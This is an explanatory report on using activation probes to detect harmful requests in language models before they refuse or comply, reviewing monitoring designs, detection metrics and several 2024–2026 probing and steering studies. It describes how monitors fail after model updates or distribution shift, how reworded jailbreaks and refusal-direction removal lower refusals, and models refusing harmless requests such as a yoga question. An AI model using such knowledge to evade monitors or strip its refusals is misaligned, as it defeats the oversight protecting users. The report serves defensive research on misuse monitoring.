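# Detecting harmful intent in language models before they refuse or comply, and its limits as an early warning of misuse

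## Why look inside a model before it answers, and how this is done

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take requests from almost anyone, and a few users want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Developers train the models to decline such requests, but the training is not reliable enough on its own, so they also run monitoring systems alongside the models. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that act once a model is in use.

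Most monitors classify the text of the user's request, the model's answer or both, usually with a second language model. Others use the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe takes these numbers as input and returns a score. Researchers train the probe on activations from requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless, without changing the model itself.

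A language model processes a whole request before it produces the first word of its answer. If its activations at that point already differ reliably enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a developer can get a warning of misuse before the model answers, whether it then refuses or complies.

### From the request to the first word

A user might type a one-line request such as "Write an email from a bank that gets the reader to type in a password." Software first splits the request into tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. It also adds other text around the request, such as the developer's instructions, any earlier conversation, and markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model therefore receives more text than the user typed, sometimes much more. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation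 with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable public models, its safety checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so material that the user never typed can set off a block.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It is a convenient place to attach a probe because whatever the lower layers have computed about a token is available there, both to the probe and to every higher layer. In the example, the vector for "password" starts as little more than the word. In higher layers, it can also carry the information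 that the password belongs to somebody else and that the email is a trick.

A token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position in the prompt has access to all of the text. Once the top layer has processed that position, the prompt pass is over. The model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one as the first word of the answer. The model will probably write the email if that word is "Subject" and refuse if it is "Sorry". Each further token takes another pass through the layers, so an answer of a thousand tokens needs about a thousand passes.

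Many current models reason between reading the prompt and answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a family of models it released in July, describes models that can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. The first token after the prompt pass then begins the reasoning, and the user still sees no answer. The prompt pass works as before, but the developer has more time and more text and activations to examine.

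A probe can read any layer and any token, and research groups choose differently. *SafeDepth* (2026) trains a separate probe for every layer and places each one on the final token of the input, where the whole request is available. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google that read a single layer from the middle of the model. They score every token of the prompt and combine the scores, which helps when one harmful line sits inside a very long document. Probes can also run while the model answers. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was deploying probes that monitor Claude's internal activity as it generates responses. An exchange classifier judges the request and the answer together as the model writes the answer, so it has more information than a probe on the prompt alone, but gets it later.

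The mildest thing a developer can do with the score is log it and leave the answer unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, considers such logs useful because analysts can later find patterns that real-time systems miss, but it also notes that users may not want anyone to keep their conversations.

A developer can also escalate doubtful cases through a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes those cases to one that uses more, and then perhaps to a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system does this, and when activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, it also pauses the text going to the user while a separate check decides. Another option is to hand the request to a weaker model, which limits the damage without cutting the user off. Anthropic does this by default for most blocked requests in the apps that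 run its Fable models. If users turn switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, after complaints from researchers, Anthropic would start telling users when requests about building frontier AI models triggered the switch.

Blocking is the bluntest option. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes a block that comes before any output from one that comes partway through. It tells programmers to discard the partial text in the second case, but anyone who watched the text appear has already read it.

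### Why a refusal is not enough

A refusal stops one answer but does not by itself alert anyone. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when one of Anthropic's classifiers intervenes, the response carries a machine-readable marker and usually the policy category, but when the model itself declines, the refusal comes back as ordinary text. Even a marked refusal arrives as a successful response, so a company that built its product on Claude and watches only its error rate will not notice it. Somebody could ask for the bank email in thirty versions, be refused each time, and go undetected because no one reads the log.

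Detecting harmful intent matters because serious misuse rarely fits into one request. OpenAI's threat model for biology assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and its threat model for cyberattacks assumes dozens to hundreds of turns. On those assumptions, detecting a malicious user is more useful than blocking any single answer. Once someone detects misuse, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it where they can, and ban the accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports that this team found and disrupted a series of cyber operations that used Claude.

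When a model mistakenly complies with a harmful request, the error is even harder to find. The exchange looks normal on the developer's servers, and the user, the only person who knows something went wrong, has no reason to report it.

Probing activations is also cheaper than monitoring text with a second model. A text monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the bill, as Kramár and colleagues point out. *Activation Monitoring*, a paper on the merits of internal signals for oversight, lists the same overhead as a weakness of text monitors. A probe instead reads activations that the model has to compute anyway, and it adds little computation of its own. A simple probe on a vector of 5,000 numbers performs 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model that uses ten billion parameters for each token performs roughly ten billion, or two million times as many. More elaborate probes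 need more computation, but still far less than the model. A developer can therefore afford to run one on every request, which is necessary when searching for rare events.

The remaining reason to look inside a model before it answers is to have more time to respond. A warning at the end of the prompt pass comes before the user has received anything, so the developer can still choose any of the options above. Halfway through an answer, some of those options are gone. When a model acts as an agent, running programs and sending messages over many steps, a late warning may come after the model has already taken the action in question.

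These are reasons to want the signal, not evidence that it is accurate. They also apply only to whoever operates the model. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately has no need to attach a monitor. Each probe also fits only one model, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

### Signal against outcome

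Developers can compare a probe's score (high or low) with the model's response (refusal or compliance) to see where an early signal would add information to the records they already have.

| | Model refused | Model complied |
|---|---|---|
| **High signal** | A likely attempt at misuse that failed. A log of refusals already contains it. | Misuse that got through, or a false alarm. Nothing else in the records marks it out. |
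| **Low signal** | An overcautious refusal, or a harmful request that the probe missed. | Ordinary use, plus any misuse that both the model and the probe missed. |

A high score agrees with a refusal, but a developer could have found these cases by searching the answers for refusals. The score is still of some use, because refusals are numerous and a developer who wants to review accounts needs a way to rank them.

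When a model refuses a request despite a low probe score for harmful intent, the problem is mostly poor service. Models decline many legitimate requests, including medical questions, so the low score gives the developer a reason to check what went wrong. In some of these cases, the probe's score will be wrong.

In most traffic, the probe's signal is low and the model complies. Misuse is hardest to detect in these cases because neither the model nor the probe has reacted to it. A lack of alerts from the monitor is therefore weak evidence that nobody is misusing the model.

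The cell that adds the most information is the one where the signal is high and the model complies. A log of refusals contains none of these cases. If the probe is right about even some of them, it identifies harmful output that reached users, and users whose other requests deserve a look. Suppose the person with the bank email gets five refusals and then succeeds with a sixth wording. The refusal log shows only the five failures, so the person appears to have given up. Adding the high-scoring compliance shows that they stopped because they got what they wanted.

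Besides actual misuse, this cell contains harmless requests that only look harmful, which the model was right to answer, and risky requests from professionals whom the developer has cleared to make them. When misuse is rare, these legitimate requests can easily outnumber the cases of misuse.

The table's columns are less distinct than they look. OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions because a yes-or-no refusal works poorly for dual-use subjects, where a biology question, for example, may have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A model trained this way can comply in part. A request that goes to a weaker model also gets an answer, though a less useful one. To support the comparison, a log has to record how much help the user got and from which model, as well as whether the reply contained a refusal phrase such as "sorry".

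### Topic, harmfulness, refusal and purpose

A high score from a probe is ambiguous because at least four properties of a request tend to occur together, and the probe could have learned any of them.

The topic is what the request is about. The bank email is about phishing, and so is a question from a pensioner who wants to know how to recognize it. Some safeguards are designed to detect the topic. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier only determines whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity, and a slower model then assesses whether the content is dangerous. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, which amounts to filtering by topic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends that choice as a tradeoff that allowed an earlier release, and describes how the company later changed the filter to allow everyday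 health and teaching questions.

A request is harmful if carrying it out would help someone do damage. People judge this against a policy, which can be hard. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request about purifying the toxin would look harmful out of context. Harmfulness also depends on the answer, which is the argument for safe-completions, so labeling the prompt alone is a simplification.

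The tendency to refuse is a property of the model, so a developer can change it while the request stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September, reports that the company trained the model to refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model may then answer a question from one user and refuse the same question from another. Researchers can also alter an open model so that it no longer refuses, which produces a refusal-removed model, but the bank email is just as harmful when such a model writes it.

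A user's purpose is what they mean to do with the answer. A thief and a security trainer preparing a drill for bank staff can type exactly the same prompt. The prompt pass is then identical for both, so no probe on it can tell them apart. Developers who need to know the purpose look for evidence outside the prompt. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the safeguards for security professionals, checks identity documents and business registrations. For offensive work by in-house red teams (staff who attack their own company's systems to test them), it also requires confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Users do sometimes state their purpose, and the program bars any request with stated malicious intent, whoever makes it. But people with bad intentions seldom state them, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous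 tasks look like ordinary research.

In the research literature, "harmful intent" nearly always refers to a label that people or a classifier gave to a prompt. At best, that label captures the prompt's harmfulness, not what the user wants.

An early warning of misuse needs a signal for harmfulness that stays high even when the model fails to refuse. If a probe has learned the topic instead, the high-scoring requests that the model answers will include many legitimate ones from people such as students and nurses. If it has learned the model's tendency to refuse, few requests will both score high and be answered, because the score drops when the model is about to comply, and the probe will do little more than predict refusals.

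### How to measure a detector

A small invented example illustrates the basic measures. Experts have labeled four of nine requests harmful. A probe gives the harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

In its simplest form, the probe that produced these scores multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, called the harm direction, and the score measures how far along it the request's activation vector lies. The developer must set a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

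Put the threshold at 0.5. The detector flags three of the four harmful requests, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It misses the remaining one, so the false-negative rate (FNR) is 25%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, the one at 0.7, which makes a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | TPR | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
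| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Which row to choose depends on how bad each kind of error is, and a serious developer has to quantify that. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets its thresholds with a formula that weighs a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all traffic is ordinary. False alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look harmful, count for much less. One example from the paper is a request to explain how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A single FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of harmless request it comes from.

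To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has four harmful and five harmless requests, which make 20 pairs. The harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five harmless ones, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC describes the whole ranking, but a working monitor operates at one threshold, usually a strict one. A probe with an excellent AUROC can still flag more harmless requests than any team could review. TPR and FPR alone also don't determine the share of alarms that are correct, because that share depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that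 are harmful.

All these numbers were measured on a particular set of test requests. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. A probe may have been trained on single questions of a few lines and then applied to whole code repositories, close to a million tokens, with one harmful instruction somewhere among them. Or it may be applied to a conversation that begins innocently and turns malicious only after several exchanges. The threshold stays at 0.5, but the 75% and the 20% no longer describe the detector's performance, and the developer needs new labeled examples to measure it again.

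## Probing studies of whether harmful requests stand out before the answer

The simplest way to obtain a harm direction takes two averages and a subtraction. A researcher runs a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones through the model and records one activation vector per request from a chosen layer. The average harmful vector minus the average harmless vector points from the typical harmless request toward the typical harmful one. Dividing the result by its own length gives a direction of length one:

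w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is a group's average and the double bars denote a vector's length. The probe scores a new request by projecting the request's activation vector onto w, so the numbers in w are the probe's weights.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmless requests average (1, 0) and the harmful ones (3, 2). The difference is (2, 2), which has a length of about 2.83, so w is about (0.71, 0.71). The harmless average projects to 0.71 and the harmful average to 3.54, so the threshold, halfway between them, is 2.12. A new prompt at (2.5, 1.5) scores 2.83, so the probe flags it.

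A prompt at (4, 0) would also score 2.83, although it lies far from both averages, because movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score. A real activation vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the probe uses only the vector's position along one line.

The mean difference is a good choice when both groups scatter equally in all directions, which real activations rarely do. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this by giving less weight to noisy dimensions. If the second coordinate in the example had four times the variance of the first, LDA would give its difference a quarter of the weight, and the direction would change from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.97, 0.24). Another method starts from the mean difference and adjusts it step by step to optimize a smoothed version of the AUROC, so that as many harmful requests as possible score above harmless ones.

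### Twelve small models and 200 examples

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests both the mean difference and the AUROC-optimized direction on 12 small open models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with three variants of each: a base model, trained only to continue text; an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer requests; and a refusal-removed model.

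Llorente-Saguer split the data by source so that the test would include kinds of prompts absent from the probe's training data. Llorente-Saguer fitted the probe on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and used another 50 from each to choose the layer. The test set combined 370 unused AdvBench prompts and 500 unused Alpaca prompts with three new sources: 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench, and 250 harmless questions from XSTest that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Llorente-Saguer also removed final punctuation, which alone was almost enough to predict the labels.

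A prompt has many tokens but the probe takes one vector, so the main experiment used max-pooling, which keeps the highest value each dimension reached at any token. It used the request without turn markers, because base models have none.

The optimized direction reached a mean AUROC of 0.982, and no model fell below 0.970. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 79.7% of the harmful requests. The plain mean difference had a similar AUROC of 0.975 but detected only 70.6%. Models with refusal removed had nearly the same AUROC as their instruction-tuned counterparts.

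Llorente-Saguer points out that two probes can have nearly the same AUROC but differ by nine percentage points in the share of harmful requests they catch, a difference that would matter to a developer. The strict threshold is also hard to estimate. With 750 harmless test prompts, an FPR of 1% means seven or eight false alarms, so the result depends on a few difficult prompts. For one refusal-removed Qwen2.5 model, the 95% interval for the mean-difference probe's TPR runs from 33% to 62%.

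The high AUROCs should be compared with those of a control that used a random direction. The labeled examples were used only to choose which end of that direction to call harmful, yet it reached an AUROC of up to 0.74. Harmful and harmless benchmark prompts evidently differ in so many ways that almost any direction in the activations separates them a little. However, the random direction caught at most 8% of the harmful requests at the strict threshold, so the fitted directions do detect something much more specific.

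The optimized direction detected fewer harmful requests from sources not used in training. Against ordinary Alpaca prompts, it caught 86.7% of the AdvBench requests but only 59.6% of those from HarmBench and 65% of those from JailbreakBench. The overall rate of 79.7% depends heavily on AdvBench, which supplied the training examples and more than half of the harmful test prompts. AUROC barely reflects the lower detection rates, staying at about 0.96 on both new sets.

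The probe did better when the harmless prompts were the XSTest hard negatives, catching 76.9% of the HarmBench requests and 80.7% of those from JailbreakBench. This is surprising, since the alarming words in XSTest's prompts would seem to make the task harder. Alpaca's instructions may resemble AdvBench's more closely than XSTest's short questions do. If so, the probe is responding partly to the form of a request as well as to its harmfulness.

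Llorente-Saguer ran three open text classifiers on the same test set: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. All three are language models trained specifically to judge safety. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did better than the probe, and ShieldGemma did worse.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR on HarmBench | TPR on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized harm direction | 0.982 | 79.7% | 59.6% | 65.0% |
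| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.994 | 93.2% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns use Alpaca as the harmless set. The comparison is uneven because the text classifiers have several times as many parameters as the probed models and were trained on many more prompts than the probe's 200. But the classifiers take 50 to 90 milliseconds per request on a desktop graphics card, while the probe adds only about 4.

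The probe's true positive rate rose to 90.8%, close to that of Llama Guard 3, when Llorente-Saguer restored the turn markers on the four instruction-tuned models and read the last token of the prompt. Without the markers, the rate at the last token was only 69.3%. The higher rate is encouraging for detecting misuse just before the model answers. However, an instruction-tuned model's activations at the last token may already reflect a coming refusal, so the probe could be detecting that as well as the harmfulness of the request.

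Detection does not seem to get worse as models get larger, since the mean-difference probe kept an AUROC of about 0.99 on Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. All of these tests used single English requests in clean formatting, so they did not measure how the probe performs in long conversations or other languages.

### Two harm directions in one layer

The same experiments give a good reason not to conclude that the harm direction is where the model stores harmfulness, even though the direction works this well.

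In the instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer kept the layer and the input the same and read the vector either by max-pooling over the tokens or from the last token alone. The resulting harm directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, where 0 degrees would mean identical and 90 completely unrelated. Both directions still worked, each with an average AUROC of about 0.99 on its own kind of vector. When each was applied to the other's kind of vector, the averages were still 0.98 and 0.94.

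In the two-dimensional example, the horizontal and vertical axes are 90 degrees apart, but the average for harmful requests lies two units further along each axis than the average for harmless ones, so either axis alone would make a usable probe. Activations have far more dimensions, so there is more room for different directions that separate the same two groups.

A second experiment tested whether the directions carry the same information. Llorente-Saguer removed the component along the last-token direction from every activation vector, then fitted a new direction to what remained. The AUROC fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for last-token vectors, but changed by at most 0.02 for max-pooled vectors from the same layer.

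The large drop is partly due to arithmetic. In the earlier example, subtracting the component along w moves both averages to the same point, (0.5, −0.5), so a straight line can do little to separate the two groups. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the model stores its knowledge of harm in one place. The max-pooled result is more informative because the arithmetic didn't guarantee that removing the direction one probe depends on would leave another probe intact, as it did.

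A probe therefore finds a direction that works for one model, one layer and one way of reading the activations, rather than a single definitive harm feature. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two readings reflect one underlying feature or separate ones. For developers, a harm direction should come with a full description of how to read the activations. Researchers also can't assume that erasing one harm direction erases the model's information about harm.

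### After a model update

Developers often replace their models, and a monitor trained on the old version may not work on the new one. Llorente-Saguer tested this by fitting the mean difference on each family's base model and applying it unchanged to the instruction-tuned version.

The direction still worked after instruction tuning in three model families. Tuning rotated it by 17 to 39 degrees, but the old direction's AUROC stayed within 0.010 of that of a newly fitted one. The losses at the strict threshold were larger but tolerable, at most about seven percentage points.

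Gemma-3 was the exception, because instruction tuning rotated its harm direction by 73 degrees. A direction fitted to the instruction-tuned model caught 75.1% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the direction carried over from the base model. The tuned model still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as the base model did, but along a different direction.

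This failure would be easy to overlook because the AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.922, which many teams would accept. Meanwhile, the share of harmful requests that the monitor missed rose from a quarter to more than four-fifths. The test also favored the monitor by resetting the threshold for the updated model. A live monitor that kept its old threshold could have a false positive rate different from the intended one, as well as a low true positive rate.

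Repairing the monitor takes little data or compute. The mean difference stops improving after about 50 labeled examples of each kind, and fitting it takes less than a millisecond once the activations are available. It is harder to know when the monitor needs repair, so a developer should measure the TPR at the working threshold after every update, on requests that resemble real use.

How often updates do this kind of damage is uncertain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found no such collapse in four larger base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that look harmful with harmful requests in similar words, and then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's instruction-tuned version, and a reasoning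 model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on the output of its R1 model. The harm direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

Simple geometry partly reconciles these results. If rotation were the only change, the old direction would keep a share of the gap between the groups equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 82% at 35 degrees and 29% at 73 degrees. Tsatsos found that the probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%, more than the cosine predicts. So moderate rotations seem harmless, and Gemma-3's rotation was far outside the range that Tsatsos observed. Nobody has explained why it was so much larger. However, these transfer results are AUROCs, and AUROC also stayed reasonably high for Gemma-3.

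The probes in this study also had a weakness unrelated to updates, flagging 29% to 42% of a separate set of hard negatives. Llorente-Saguer's probe, by comparison, handled XSTest easily. The contrast suggests that results on one set of hard negatives are a poor guide to results on another.

### Reading more layers

Three other detectors use more than a single direction in a single layer. Liu, He and colleagues built Sentinel (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026), which trains a small probe on every layer, keeps the layers that perform well and do not duplicate each other, and feeds their activations into one final classifier. Mohammad and Bayazıt built HERALD (*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, 2026), which tracks how a request's score changes from the first layer to the last. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (*Safety Beyond the Interface*,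 2026) read only the final layer, but with a much larger classifier of 12.6 million parameters.

The main results for HERALD and the final-layer probe are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with the TPR. F1 is high only when both are high, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Models | Activations it reads | Training data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
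| Sentinel, Liu and colleagues | Six Qwen and Llama models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Last token, five to eight layers | 1,000 sexually explicit image descriptions; 1,000 sentences about home life | Accuracy of 90.5% to 93.7%, averaged over four test sets |
| HERALD, Mohammad and Bayazıt | Four models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Last token, all layers | WildGuardMix, a collection of labeled prompts | F1 of 84.7 to 89.3, averaged over eight test sets |
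| Probe by Khatri and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token, final layer | A separate probe for each of three datasets | F1 of 99.1, 82.7 and 83.5 |

The scores are not comparable across rows, since the test sets and measures differ. The training data matter more anyway.

Sentinel's false alarm rate depended heavily on the test set. Its harmful examples were descriptions of explicit images, and its harmless ones were short sentences about the warmth of home that an OpenAI model had written. Three of its four main test sets also come from research on image generators, and it raised no false alarms on them. The fourth mixes tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text, and Sentinel's accuracy on it was about 84%. The reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the prompts in this set were harmful and that Sentinel flagged more than nine in ten of the harmless ones, so flagging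 every prompt would have been just as accurate. At a false positive rate of 1%, Sentinel caught between 5% and 26% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model.

This is probably because a tweet resembles neither an explicit image description nor a cozy sentence about home, and nothing in the training data taught the classifier to label it harmless. Like accuracy, F1 does not reveal the failure. Sentinel's F1 on this set was about 91 because most of the prompts were harmful.

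When Liu and colleagues reworded harmful prompts to look innocent, the models' refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6%. An early warning would add most in these cases, where the signal is high but the model complies. However, a probe that flags most prompts will also flag the reworded ones, so interpreting the result requires measuring how often the probe flags innocent prompts with the same wording added.

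For each score, Khatri and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same dataset. Their best score, 99.1, comes from WildJailbreak, but they kept only the plain prompts and left out the disguised ones, so it doesn't measure how well the probe detects jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. On AEGIS 2.0, a set of labeled conversations with language models, the probe scored 83.5, ahead of WildGuard at 81.9 and Llama Guard 3 at 77.3. That is a good result for such a small probe, although it was trained on the same dataset. BeaverTails labels the harmfulness of answers, so the probe's score of 82.7 there is weak evidence that it recognizes harmful requests. None of the three scores shows how the probe performs on data from a new source, and the paper doesn't report a true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

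HERALD has the most careful tests of the three. For every layer, Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted an LDA direction and measured how closely the last token's vector aligned with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, scores for harmful requests stayed near zero for about the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle ones, and ended at roughly 0.4 or higher. Scores for harmless requests stayed near zero throughout. HERALD summarizes this curve in seven numbers, including the final score, the total rise, the share of steps that go up, and the layer at which the score first passes a set level. A neural network with 288 parameters uses these numbers to classify the request.

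The curve adds less than its prominence in the paper suggests. On OLMo2-7B, HERALD's best model, the final value alone scored 87.8 and the full curve 89.3. On WildJailbreak with disguised prompts, the gain was somewhat larger, from 96.3 to 98.4. The choice between LDA and the plain mean difference made a difference of 0.8 points. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harm directions with random ones, HERALD still scored 79.9, which again shows how easy it is to separate harmful from harmless prompts in these benchmarks.

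Llama Guard 3, the best of the four text classifiers in the comparison, averaged 87.8. HERALD beat it on OLMo2-7B and trailed it on the other three models. HERALD's lead on WildJailbreak is partly due to the training and test prompts sharing a source. On the 412 test prompts that Mohammad and Bayazıt identified as least similar to the training data, the lead shrank to 0.9 points, with HERALD scoring 95.7 and Llama Guard 3 scoring 94.8.

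Training on one dataset and testing on another reduced performance more. With Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 on HarmBench fell from 97.6 to 84.9 when the training data came from AEGIS instead of WildGuardMix. HERALD rarely raised false alarms on math and programming tasks, but it flagged 3% to 6% of ordinary Alpaca prompts, depending on the model. That is several times the 1% that Llorente-Saguer used as a limit.

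Mohammad and Bayazıt repeated the HERALD experiment on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on, reading the activations before any reasoning had begun. The average F1 fell by only 1.3 points. The signal is therefore available once the model has processed the prompt, even when a long chain of thought follows, except for requests whose harmfulness emerges only during that reasoning.

The studies differ on where in the model the signal appears. Liu and colleagues could separate their two groups after the first layer of Qwen3-4B, as would be expected if vocabulary alone could distinguish them. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe a gradual buildup, which they interpret as the model working out the intent behind the words. Their results complicate this interpretation, because jailbreaks, which are supposed to hide their intent, crossed the set level at layer 7 on average, while direct harmful requests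 crossed it only at layer 14. Perhaps the early layers respond to the elaborate framing of jailbreaks before they represent anything about harm. In Llorente-Saguer's models, three families gave high AUROCs from the early layers on, but in Qwen2.5 the AUROC for the mean difference fell below 0.80 through most of the network and recovered only near the top.

The effect of token choice varies just as much between studies. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one lowered HERALD's score by about two points, but it cut Sentinel's accuracy on one image-prompt set to 33%. The literature doesn't settle these choices, so developers have to test them on the model in question.

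### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label and that a classifier of a certain complexity can extract it. If a single direction separates the groups, the activations already represent the information in a simple form. Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the model's activations, but their classifier has six layers and could have done some of the separating itself. The other studies provide stronger support for that conclusion.

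A probe can fail to detect harmful requests even when the model's activations contain the information needed to do so. In the Qwen2.5 layers where the mean difference did badly, another of Llorente-Saguer's probes, which compares the angles of activation vectors and ignores their length, kept an AUROC above 0.95.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The residual stream carries many kinds of information about a prompt, including its wording, language and length, and a probe can pick up any of it that correlates with the label. The model might write the same answer without that information. Liu and colleagues state that their probes measure separability and do not show that the model uses these features when it generates text.

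A probe may work as an alarm just by detecting a signal of a harmful request, even if that signal doesn't affect the model's answer. But the developer wants to rely on it when the model fails to refuse, so it helps to know whether the signal affects the answer or is a side effect that could disappear with the next update.

To test whether the harm direction affects a model's answer, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran a small test with 200 jailbreak prompts of a kind that the models they studied normally refuse. When they removed the harm direction from a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the prompts, the refusal rate dropped from 94.5% to 61%. When they removed it from an early or late layer instead, the rate was still 88% or 89%.

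## Intervention studies of whether the model acts on the signal

In their test, Mohammad and Bayazıt kept the prompts the same and changed only the activations, so the change in activations must have caused the drop in refusals, a causal link that a probe alone can't establish.

More often, researchers add a direction instead of taking one away, which they call steering. They run a prompt through the model, add a vector to the residual stream at one layer, and let the remaining layers compute as usual:

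x′ = x + αv

In this formula, x is the activation vector before the change, v is the direction, and α sets the strength. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless requests averaged (1, 0) and harmful ones averaged (3, 2). Adding the difference, (2, 2), moves a typical harmless request's activation to where those of harmful requests usually are. If the model then refuses the request, the later layers must respond to something along that direction.

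Another method, patching, copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. Both methods need a control, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model. A fair control is a random vector of the same length.

### One direction that governs refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied steering to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For every layer and every template token after the request, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They kept the difference vector with the strongest effect on refusals.

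Adding that vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The models also depended on this direction to refuse harmful requests.

The name "refusal direction" comes from this effect. The direction was computed as the mean difference between prompts labeled harmful and prompts labeled harmless. Because chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, that difference could have captured harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Researchers nevertheless often used the direction to measure harmfulness.

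*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) identified several directions that control refusal independently, so an account based on a single direction is too simple. It also showed that changing one direction can affect another, even when the two are at right angles. A wide angle between a harm direction and a refusal direction is therefore only weak evidence that the model computes harm and refusal separately.

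### Two token positions

To separate harmfulness from refusal, a study needs cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

Zhao and colleagues read the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. The model has the full request available at both positions. At each one, they checked whether the activations for mishandled requests were closer to those for harmful requests the model refused or to those for harmless requests it answered.

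| Mishandled request | Resembles, at the end of the request | Resembles, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

Suppose a model wrongly refuses the pensioner who wants to know how to recognize a phishing email. At the end of the question, its activations would still resemble those for other harmless questions, but a few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they would resemble those for refused requests.

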